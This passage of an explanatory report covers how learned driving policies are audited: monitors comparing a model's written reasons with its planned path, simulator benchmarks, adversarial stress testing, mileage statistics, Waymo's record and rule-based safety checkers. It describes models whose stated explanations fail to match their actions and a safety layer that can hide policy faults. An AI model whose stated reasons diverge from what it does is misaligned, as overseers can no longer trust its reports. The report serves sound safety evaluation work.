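A change in the written reason can warn that the car's planned path has changed, even if the reason doesn't explain the decision. Researchers ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 scenarios and disturbed its camera images with noise, fog or extreme lighting, in about 18,000 runs. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the written reason changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. Across individual runs, the correlation between changes in the reason and changes in the path was 0.53, so the warning is far from perfect.

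For this purpose, the text doesn't have to influence the path, because bad images can disturb both and a computer can easily detect a change in the text. But the experiment compared each disturbed run with a clean run of the same scene, and a car on the road has no clean copy of its camera images. A monitor would instead have to compare several reasons written for the same moment, or reasons from one moment to the next.

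A monitor that flags any change in the written explanation could raise many false alarms. Mayumu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-R1 gave differing reasons in 88 of 100 clips when only the random seed changed. Some of these differences may be harmless rewording, so a monitor should compare the stated decisions and objects instead of the exact words. It would still miss some failures. When the team blurred and partly covered the front camera's images, the path changed but the text didn't in 14.3% of runs.

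Another kind of monitor compares the model's written explanation with the path it plans. The program that computes NVIDIA's consistency reward already does this during training, and engineers could run a similar check in the car before it follows each path. The check could catch a model that writes "stop" but plans to drive on. Mayumu and colleagues propose using a second, smaller model to do this, but they haven't tested it.

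A consistency monitor can't detect an error that appears in both the text and the path. When Alpamayo 1.5 hit the simulated pedestrians, the text described accelerating on a clear road and the car drove on, so the monitor would have detected no mismatch. Catching this error requires checking the text against the scene, using a detector that doesn't depend on the same model.

### Training models to act on their reasons

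A comparison of Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 suggests that training can give the text more influence over the planned path. In the Uber tests, inserting a reason to stop shortened the path by 0.04 to 0.07 metres in Alpamayo-R1 and by 0.35 to 0.39 metres in Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between text and path. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

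This training may make a model worse at reasoning about causes. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in nuScenes scenes, such as whether the car would behave differently if a certain parked van were absent. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family on which Alpamayo is based, answered 70.6% correctly. The researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, which may explain part of the gap.

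Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward caused the losses, because it favours explanations that fit ordinary driving over correct answers to unusual questions. OpenREAD, whose training rewards correct answers separately from good paths, lost only 2.3 percentage points compared with its base model. They present the reward's role as a hypothesis because they compared only three models trained by reinforcement learning and didn't retrain any with a different reward.

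Rewarding agreement between the model's text and its path also doesn't test whether the stated cause affected the path. Engineers could instead remove the named object from some training scenes and reward the model only if its text and path both change in the way the original reason implied. If the model wrote "slow down for the red light", it should plan to keep going when the light is removed and nothing else is in the way. To earn the reward, the model would have to name something its path depends on. To check whether the training had worked, an auditor would need to repeat the test with scenes and kinds of objects that the engineers had not used.

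## What can simulation and road miles show before release?

Auditors study a policy's features, concepts or written reasons to learn why it drives as it does. A manufacturer can also let the policy drive and count what goes wrong, without explaining why. This requires a simulator or a very large number of road miles.

### Scripted simulators

CARLA, the open-source simulator in which TransFuser and several other planners drove, works much like a video game. Designers built its towns by hand, and scripts create hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. The Bench2Drive benchmark tests a policy on 220 CARLA routes covering 44 types of scenario. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), each route is only about 150 metres long and contains a single hazard.

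Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.7 for running a red light or 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Its success rate is the share of routes completed without any infraction. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), the best planner compared, TFv6, had a driving score of 94.70 out of 100 and a success rate of 82.1%. It therefore failed on about 18% of routes and lost about 30 points on each on average, the same as for running one red light on a completed route.

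The 220 routes total about 33 kilometres, so TFv6 failed roughly once every 840 metres. Every route included a deliberately placed hazard, so this isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving. TFv6 also learned by imitating a rule-based program that reads exact positions from the simulator, rather than by imitating people. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out that such a program can exist only in simulation, and that it is easier to imitate than a human driver because it chooses its speed more consistently.

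Policies usually train on the same types of CARLA scenario they are tested on, so a high score may partly reflect memory. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured this with 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned planners fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. SimLingo, for example, succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the changed ones. A rule-based program that the team extended to handle the new scenarios succeeded on 95.3%, so nearly all the changed routes were solvable.

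In one scenario, vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road. TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed. In another scenario, a wall stood across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four best planners' scores fell from near-perfect to zero. These paired routes work like counterfactual edits in closed loop, and an auditor can run them without access to a planner's weights.

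### Streets rebuilt from recordings

CARLA's images don't look like real camera images, so a policy trained on real roads may drive badly there for that reason alone. Newer simulators rebuild real streets from recorded drives. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that represents a street as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. The software adjusts the blobs until the images it computes from the recorded camera positions match the recorded images. It can then compute what the cameras would see from other positions.

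These images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. A separate network repairs them, and the team tested the repaired images by running each planner's object detector on them. UniAD's detector kept at least 94% of its accuracy up to 3 metres from the path, while VAD's kept 96% at 2 metres and 88% at 3. The team therefore trusts a simulated step only within 3 metres of the path for UniAD and 2 metres for VAD, and only if the car's heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one. Even on the recorded path, UniAD's detection score was lower with computed images (0.265) than with real ones (0.380).

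The behaviour of other traffic can distort the results too. Li and colleagues ran four planners through 656 pairs of simulations. In one run, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and in the other they could brake for the planner's car. Collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 when the traffic could react. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, in which a replayed vehicle drove into the planner's car because that car was no longer where it had been in the recording. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139. In their abstract, Li and colleagues present this rise as evidence that replay undercounts at-fault collisions, but the difference could be due to chance.

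With reacting traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions in *AETHER* happened in a step that the team trusts. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the planner or the image caused the collision. *RECAST* (2026) reports a related problem, that the same planner, GTRS-Dense, drove differently depending on how the simulator drew the other cars. *AETHER* also doesn't simulate traffic lights yet, so it can't test whether a car stops at a red light.

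*ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) gives recent scores for AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator of this type. A failed scene scores zero, and other scenes are graded by progress along the route. An incident is a collision that the planner caused or a departure from the road. AlpaSim's two sets of scenes, PAI and nuPlan, come from different recordings.

| Planner | PAI score | PAI km per incident | nuPlan score | nuPlan km per incident |
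|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 50.4 | 0.68 | 91.0 | 0.63 |
| Alpamayo 1 | 56.0 | 0.96 | – | – |
| TransFuser-K1 | 78.4 | 1.44 | 90.3 | 0.72 |
| ARGUS+ | 87.3 | 2.84 | 96.1 | 2.00 |

DrivoR scores 93.7 on NAVSIM. It also does well on nuPlan, the source of NAVSIM's recordings, but badly on PAI. The PAI scenes are longer, which gives errors more time to build up, and they come from cameras that DrivoR did not train with. ARGUS+, the best planner in the table, learned to drive by reinforcement learning in a simulator rather than from people. The simulator used simple drawings for images, and ARGUS+ trained mostly in traffic made up of copies of itself. Yin and colleagues then trained a new image encoder so that ARGUS+ could use realistic camera views.

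A car that caused a collision or left the road every 3 kilometres could not go on public roads. Some of these incidents are real planning errors, but computed images and replayed traffic may contribute to others, so the figures are better for comparing planners than for predicting crash rates. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) supports using them for comparison: switching from AlpaSim's usual image source to a generative one did not change the policies' ranking by total incidents. But that protocol counts an incident only if the car is within 4 metres of the recorded path, which excludes steps with unreliable images and also crashes by a policy that has gone badly off course.

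### Do simulated failures happen on real roads?

A simulator can create false confidence by missing failures that occur in reality, or raise false alarms by reporting failures that don't. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) describe both problems in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality, only eight of which tested complete end-to-end systems.

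In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a full-size car to measure how often simulation wrongly classes a case as safe or unsafe. They built a digital copy of a test track in California and simulated a right turn during which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing. They varied the pedestrian's start time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. They then repeated selected cases on the real track with a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

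About three in eight alarms were therefore false, which wastes engineers' time. About one in fifteen "safe" results was wrong, which is worse because normally nobody would check a safe result on a track. The percentages could come from as few as 8 alarms and 15 "safe" results, and they cover one manoeuvre.

Simulation results may be too optimistic for an end-to-end policy. Engineers at several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. With a modular system, they can give the planner a list of objects and test it separately. An end-to-end policy needs realistic images in every test, even if the tester only wants to know whether the car gives way. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a simulated car with a physical one and found that individual steering predictions carried over to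 the physical car, but its position in the lane did not always match. Attacks that corrupted the images caused more failures in simulation than the same kind of attack did in the real world.

Testers can filter out some false alarms by repeating a failed test in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in three different simulators. *SimFusion* (2026) searches for failures in a simulator that needs less computation, then rechecks each one in a more detailed simulator. Neither approach helps with false confidence, because failures that the first simulator misses are never rechecked. Several simulators may also share the same flaw, so Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between them doesn't establish that they match real driving.

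### Searching for failures

The simplest way to choose tests is to keep a catalogue of scenarios, taken from crash reports, recorded drives and engineers' experience, and run every new version through it. A catalogue makes versions easy to compare, but each entry stands for many possible situations. Testing every combination of 20 values for each of the three pedestrian settings in the track study would take 8,000 runs, and with ten settings it would take about 10 trillion.

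Search programs are designed to find failures in fewer runs. Fremont and colleagues wrote their safety requirement as a formula that gives each run a numerical score as well as a pass or fail. If the requirement is to stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, a run in which the car's closest distance is 2.3 metres scores 0.3, and one in which it is 1.5 metres scores −0.5. A search program can then move towards settings with lower scores, although the team sampled settings at random in this study.

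Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) applied it to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crosswalk, in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. An adversary controls the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. If s is the situation at step t and a is what the adversary does, it tries to

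maximise Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure

The probability p comes from a model of how people and sensors normally behave. A crash that requires one event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores −6.9, while one that requires three events with a probability of 1 in 100 each scores −13.8, so the adversary gets a higher score for finding the first. Without this term, it would soon find crashes that teach engineers nothing useful, such as a pedestrian sprinting into the side of the car. Reinforcement learning suits the problem because the adversary can learn from thousands of runs which early moves lead to a crash later.

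The adversary needs no information about how the policy works. In the red-light example, it could control when the light changes and what the car ahead does. If the policy relies on the car ahead, the search might show that the policy fails whenever that car runs the light. But the adversary can change only what its designers allow. If it can't alter road signs or put strange objects on trailers, the search will miss failures that depend on those changes. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

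### Recovering a natural crash rate

A list of failures doesn't show how often they would happen on the road. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in Nature, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) train the surrounding traffic to be dangerous and then correct for the danger they have added. The correction is called importance sampling:

crash rate ≈ (1/N) · Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

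Here cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of that traffic behaviour in ordinary driving, and q is its probability in the test.

Suppose a human driver cuts in dangerously on 1 drive in 10,000, and the trained traffic does so on half of drives. Each crash after such a cut-in gets a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000. If 1,000 test drives produce 100 such crashes, the estimated natural rate is (100 × 1/5,000)/1,000, or 2 crashes per 100,000 drives. Testers would need about 5 million ordinary drives to see 100 of these crashes.

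The weight of a run is a product over many vehicles and thousands of moments, so a few runs can end up with enormous weights and make the estimate useless. Feng and colleagues therefore let the traffic behave normally most of the time and intervened only at critical moments. They also removed the uneventful moments from the adversary's training data, so it learned only from those that affect safety. They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving. They also tried the method with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles.

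The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the model of ordinary traffic used to calculate p. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the true rate of cut-in crashes is ten times the estimate. The correction also can't account for types of crashes that never occur in the test. The trained traffic exposes a policy to more dangerous manoeuvres, but failures caused by an unusual shadow or a printed picture of a road would be just as rare in the accelerated test as in the ordinary one. For an end-to-end policy, the simulated vehicles also have to look realistic in the camera images.

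### Why nobody has proved a driving policy safe

Testing can find failures, but only a proof can rule them out for every input. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave such proofs for small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units and received five numbers, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Each hidden unit passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A proof may have to consider both cases for every unit, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Their program rules out most of these without checking each one, but they also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

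NVIDIA's 2016 steering network already had 250,000 parameters, and Alpamayo 1 has about 10 billion. Newer tools can handle far larger networks than those in *Reluplex*, but they mostly prove that tiny changes to the pixels of one image don't change the output. A proof that slight noise in one picture of a red light doesn't change Alpamayo's output wouldn't apply to pictures of other red lights.

Even with faster computers, engineers would still have the problem of specifying what to prove. For the aircraft networks, they could write "the other aircraft is far away and much slower" as limits on the inputs, but nobody can write "there is a red light ahead" as a condition on millions of pixel values. If engineers used another network to recognise the light, the proof would hold only when that network is right. A proof about a whole drive would also need a mathematical model of how the car moves,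 what its cameras will record next and how other people will respond.

### How many miles are enough?

Real roads avoid the doubts about simulated images and traffic, but serious crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research institute RAND, worked out the consequences in *Driving to Safety*. If a car causes deaths at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is about e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a test fleet needs enough death-free miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

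e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

"Driving to Safety" used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate a requirement of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 250 million miles.

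This is the least demanding version of the test because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the required distance rises from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or 395 million miles at the 2024 rate. Even a car twice as safe as the average human driver would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 250 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

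The national average may also be the wrong comparison because it includes drunk drivers, motorcycles and fast rural roads. If sober drivers cause only 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles on the streets where a company's robotaxis operate, the company would need 500 million death-free miles to show that its cars have a lower death rate.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The formula assumes that r stays the same throughout the test. A retrained policy can have a different rate, so strictly speaking, the count of miles starts again at zero. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new policy every two months, each version covers about 35 million miles. If nobody dies in that time, the company can say with 95% confidence only that this version's rate is below 8.6 deaths per 100 million miles, or about seven times the human rate.

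Resetting the mileage count to zero after an update is too strict if the update only changes the route display, but may be right if the company has retrained the whole network. Miles from an earlier version count as evidence for the new one to the extent that the two drive alike, which can't be established from the mileage alone. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods for identifying which evidence remains valid after an update. Rerunning the old version's scenario catalogue on the new version would be a start.

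*Sim2Val* (2025) uses simulation to get more information from each real mile. Engineers simulate the drives the car completed on the road, along with many others. If the simulated results for the real routes are better than the simulated average, those routes were probably easy, so the engineers adjust the road result downwards. With plenty of simulated drives and a correlation of ρ between simulated and real results, this standard technique reduces the required number of real drives to about 1 − ρ² of the original, or 19% for a correlation of 0.9. It works for frequent events such as hard braking but helps little with deaths, because engineers can't measure how well simulated deaths match real ones when the test fleet has had none.

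### Waymo's record

Waymo has collected more evidence of this kind than any other company in this account. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. By those figures, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 injury crashes.

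Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. With this many crashes, chance adds little uncertainty. The reduction would be between roughly 79% and 84%, leaving aside any error in the human benchmark. The figures for deaths are much less certain. The total mileage is close to the 250 or 275 million miles in the calculation above, but that calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo.

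The comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, but an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often. The study compared crash rates over roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, so a single average would be a poor forecast for a new city.

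A good average can also hide a specific weakness. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

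These events caused no injuries or collisions, so they don't appear in the injury figures. Similar incidents in May had led to a pause and a set of corrections, and service had gradually resumed from late July. According to the department, the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes. The 270 million miles ended in June, before service resumed, so they couldn't show that the corrections would fail.

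Sataua also quotes Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, who cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the current system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. He adds that remote staff help the cars when they have problems. The record therefore reflects the driving policy combined with human help.

It is also uncertain how much this record shows about imitation learning, because Waymo has not published how much of its planner's training is still imitation, and a separate onboard layer checks the planner's paths. The record is good evidence that a system with a learned planner can drive safely in these cities. That evidence doesn't carry over to another company's policy just because both learned partly from human drivers.

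A new developer could collect some useful road evidence before release. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. By the same formula, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show that a car does better than this. A test fleet could drive that far, but even a car as good as Waymo's would have about a 42% chance of at least one injury crash over that distance. If safety drivers sit behind the wheel, the result is also partly due to them.

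### Is good driving enough, as it is for people?

Authorities judge human drivers by their behavior. An examiner watches a learner drive for less than an hour, and after that the authorities rely on traffic law and the driver's record. People also explain their own split-second decisions badly. If a policy has driven millions of miles and injured fewer people than human drivers would have, it seems unfair to demand an account of its reasons that no human could give. The demand also does harm if it keeps a safer driver off the road. Regulators approve medicines based on trials, even when nobody fully understands how the medicines work.

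A driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a lot about people. A learner who stops at three red lights almost certainly knows what a red light means, and can be expected to recognise one on an empty street at night. An examiner has no such background knowledge about a learned policy. One who only watched would have passed both DrivoR, which stopped for red lights it could not see while driving with memories instead of cameras, and Motional's test car, which stopped for a cyclist its planner could not detect.

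A bad habit in one human driver also affects only one car, whereas a fault in driving software affects every car that runs it. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure on the same day. Retraining can change the software abruptly after it has been tested, which doesn't happen to a person who has passed a driving test. The comparison with medicines has the same problem, because a trial tests a fixed compound, and its result doesn't automatically apply if the manufacturer changes the molecule.

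Relying on behaviour is therefore much easier to justify for a system with a long record, on the kinds of road that record covers, than for a new one. For judging the risk of injuries on city streets, Waymo's results matter more than any explanation of how its planner works. An unreleased policy has no such record, and simulated miles can substitute for one only to the extent that the simulator is accurate in the situations that matter.

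Examiners could learn more from behavioural tests by choosing situations in which different reasons lead to different actions. In the red-light example, they could test the car at an empty junction, behind a car that runs the light, and behind a car that has stopped at a green light. They could do this on closed test tracks without the network's weights. A policy that relies on the car ahead would fail the second test, even if it had stopped correctly at every red light in ordinary traffic.

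## Can a rule-based safety layer make up for an opaque policy?

A manufacturer could accept that its policy may act for the wrong reasons and add a simpler system that overrules it whenever it plans something dangerous. If engineers can check the simpler system thoroughly, they may not need to understand the policy. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, defends his company's design this way. Hawkins, in *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, quotes him as saying of Alpamayo that "we don't know what it can't do". Huang says this is why NVIDIA's conventional driving software, which engineers can verify by established procedures, is so important.

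### Propose, check, fall back

With a rule-based safety layer, the policy proposes a trajectory and a checker tests it against explicit conditions, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. If not, a fallback system supplies another trajectory or stops the car.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, calls its version Primary-Guardian-Fallback. In the slides for *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz illustrate it with lane detection. The primary system predicts where the lane is, the guardian checks whether that prediction is valid, and the fallback makes its own prediction. If each part fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined system fails with probability of order ε².

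The combination fails in three cases: the guardian accepts a wrong prediction, rejects a wrong prediction when the fallback is also wrong, or rejects a correct prediction when the fallback is wrong. Each case has a probability of about ε². If ε is 1 in 1,000, the combination fails about 3 times in a million, compared with 1,000 times for the primary system alone.

Most of this gain disappears if the primary and the guardian fail together. Suppose the guardian misses the problem in one out of ten of the primary's failures, for the same reason the primary did. The combined system then fails about 100 times in a million, over 30 times the theorem's figure.

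A checker with fixed rules doesn't change when a company retrains its driving policy, so a proof about those rules stays valid. But if the new policy is worse, the checker would have more dangerous plans to catch.

### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises five pieces of common sense: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

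d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)}

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while b_max is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car. The first three terms sum to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

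In the red-light example, the car is travelling at 12 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car doing 8. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the other values, so the ones used here are only illustrative: a response time of 0.5 seconds, with a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. This gives

d_min = 6 + 0.25 + 21.125 − 4 ≈ 23.4 metres

The gap is too short, so the situation is dangerous under RSS. After half a second, the car has to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The human in the recording braked at only 2. With these settings, a checker would overrule a policy that imitated the human perfectly. If regulators assumed the car could brake at 6 instead of 4, the safe distance would fall to 16.3 metres and the checker would not intervene.

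The proof that this works starts from the fact that the gap has to become unsafe before the rear car can hit the front car. At that moment, the required response still leaves enough room to stop, because the formula defines d_min that way. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. In traffic, the car computes a limit on its acceleration for each nearby road user and obeys the strictest.

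*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that its model avoids lengthwise collisions. The proof also applies to the Python code generated from the model, but nobody can prove anything comparable about a policy with billions of weights.

However, the following-distance rule would not stop the policy from driving through a red light at an empty junction, because there is no car ahead. Preventing that takes a separate rule and a detector that recognises the light.

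### What NVIDIA, Mercedes-Benz and Mobileye have built

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, runs two sets of NVIDIA driving software, or stacks. According to Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, an end-to-end AI system runs beside a "classical safety stack". Counterpoint Research's *In the Physical AI Era, NVIDIA Redefines Autonomous Driving* describes the first as imitation learning and the second as a rule-based fallback. The CLA's system is hands-free driver assistance, so there is also a person to take over.

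A diagram in a product brief from NVIDIA (2025) shows an end-to-end model, safety guardrails and a modular stack with its own perception, prediction and planning. The car follows either a "validated" plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan from the modular stack. The brief doesn't list the conditions a plan must meet to count as validated.

RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the car picks the safest and most comfortable path from the two stacks. This differs from rejecting only unsafe plans, and an auditor would need to know the actual selection rule, because a system that also weighs comfort might prefer the AI's smoother path in a borderline case.

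NVIDIA's certificates don't show how well the checker works. Kani reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD found NVIDIA's operating system to conform to the strictest level of ISO 26262, a standard for electronic systems in cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this standard covers hardware failures and software bugs, so a car can meet it and still crash because of a bad driving decision. Kani also writes that NVIDIA successfully completed an assessment of its driving software by another company, TÜV Rheinland, against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems, but gives no figure for how many dangerous plans the classical stack catches. The CLA's top safety rating from Euro NCAP, which Kani also cites, covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping.

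Mobileye gives learned driving a smaller role in its slides. Its network can output control commands directly, but Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz treat this output as a low-reliability backup component. They object that imitation favours common behaviour, such as rolling through a stop sign, over correct behaviour. The company's website now lists a "learned driving policy" beside "mathematical safety models", but *Driving the physical AI evolution* doesn't explain how the two interact.

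Mobileye advertises "zero events" for its driving policy, meaning that the policy never causes an accident. This is a design goal derived from the RSS proof, not a crash record, and the company counts perception errors separately. In the headline of a 2026 post, Mobileye says that TÜV SÜD "certifies" its safety approach, but in the text it says that TÜV SÜD recommended its safety management system. The recommendation is evidence about how the company manages safety and does not measure how its cars drive.

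### Can the checker see what the policy misses?

RSS relies on perception for the distance and speed of the car ahead. If perception misses a stopped car, the checker has no basis for rejecting a plan that drives into it. Smaller errors can also make an unsafe gap look safe. In the worked example, if perception reported the front car's speed as 12 metres per second instead of 8, the calculated safe distance would drop to 18.4 metres, and the 20-metre gap would pass.

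Some designs use the same perception for the policy and the safety layer. General Motors' guardrails check trajectories against physics, drivable space and safety margins. GM's *Compound AI* explains that both the trajectory generator and the guardrails can use the output of perception decoders, which depend on shared sensor encoders. An object that the encoders miss could therefore be missing from both the plan and the check.

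Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes separating the sensors, with one development car driving on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. A production car combines the two subsystems, so that the car would miss an object only if both did. NVIDIA says its classical stack has its own safety-certified perception, but separate software can still depend on the same cameras.

Separate sensors are good for detecting a stopped lorry, which reflects radar and lidar as well as light. They help much less with the red light, because radar and lidar can't read its colour. Combining sensors also requires more software. In an article carried by MacSurfer, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid objects that when engineers combine systems, they "start to multiply the potential failure modes". The combined system has to resolve disagreements between sensors. If any one sensor can trigger hard braking, false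 alarms add up, and if all must agree, one faulty sensor can prevent necessary braking. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz recommend a majority vote among three, which again works well only if the errors are independent.

### Assumptions and overcaution

The RSS proof also depends on how other people drive. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, or stops abruptly because it has hit something, the rear car may not have enough room. In the worked example, if the front car stopped instantly, a rear car keeping exactly the safe distance would be up to 4 metres short. The proof depends on the rear car's own braking too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different values for wet or icy roads, but the car has to detect those conditions to use them.

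Assuming the worst would make the car useless. With an unlimited b_max, the car would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on an electric bike could ride out at any moment. The safest speed there is a crawl, but no human drives that slowly, and a car that did would block the street.

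Even moderate settings can be too cautious. With the values from the worked example, two cars at 30 metres per second on a motorway would need a gap of 79 metres, while the common two-second rule gives 60. Other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to slow down each time. Raising b_min from 4 to 6 cuts the distance to 39 metres, but the guarantee then holds only if the car brakes at least that hard.

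Defenders of RSS reply that every driver makes such assumptions, and that in RSS they are at least written down. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, want companies to match human crash statistics and also disclose where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Written assumptions give RSS an advantage over a learned policy, because a regulator can dispute a stated value of 8 metres per second squared but can't find the corresponding assumption among a policy's weights.

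### When stopping is dangerous

A checker that brakes to avoid the car ahead may cause a crash with the car behind. Suppose the car brakes from 12 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared, which takes 18 metres. A driver 10 metres behind at the same speed travels 18 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time, then another 18 while braking at the same rate. The driver needs 36 metres to stop but has only 28, and hits the car. RSS would normally hold the driver behind responsible, but people in both cars could be hurt.

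Stopping may also leave a car in a bad place. Hawkins mentions Waymo robotaxis that blocked intersections during a blackout in San Francisco. In its safety report, NVIDIA says that a driver-assistance system that fails should return control to the driver, while a more automated one must keep operating until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition".

The fallback therefore needs to do more than brake, and the modular stack in NVIDIA's design can plan its own path. But a fallback that can cross two motorway lanes to reach the hard shoulder has to detect other cars and predict their movements, which makes it much harder to verify than a formula for following distance. Limiting it to a short, slow drive to a safe place would keep the task smaller than ordinary driving.

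### Faults that the checker hides

A working safety layer makes a policy look better than it is to anyone who watches only the car. Motional's test car, for example, stopped for a cyclist because built-in rules overrode the planner. It is fair to say that the safety layer worked as intended, but an auditor also needs to know how often the car depends on it.

Suppose a policy plans a collision once every 1,000 kilometres and the checker stops 99% of these plans, so that one collision gets through every 100,000 kilometres. If retraining makes the policy ten times worse and the checker remains as good, one gets through every 10,000 kilometres. A road test of 2,000 kilometres would probably include no collision in either case, though the number of rejected plans would rise from about 2 to 20.

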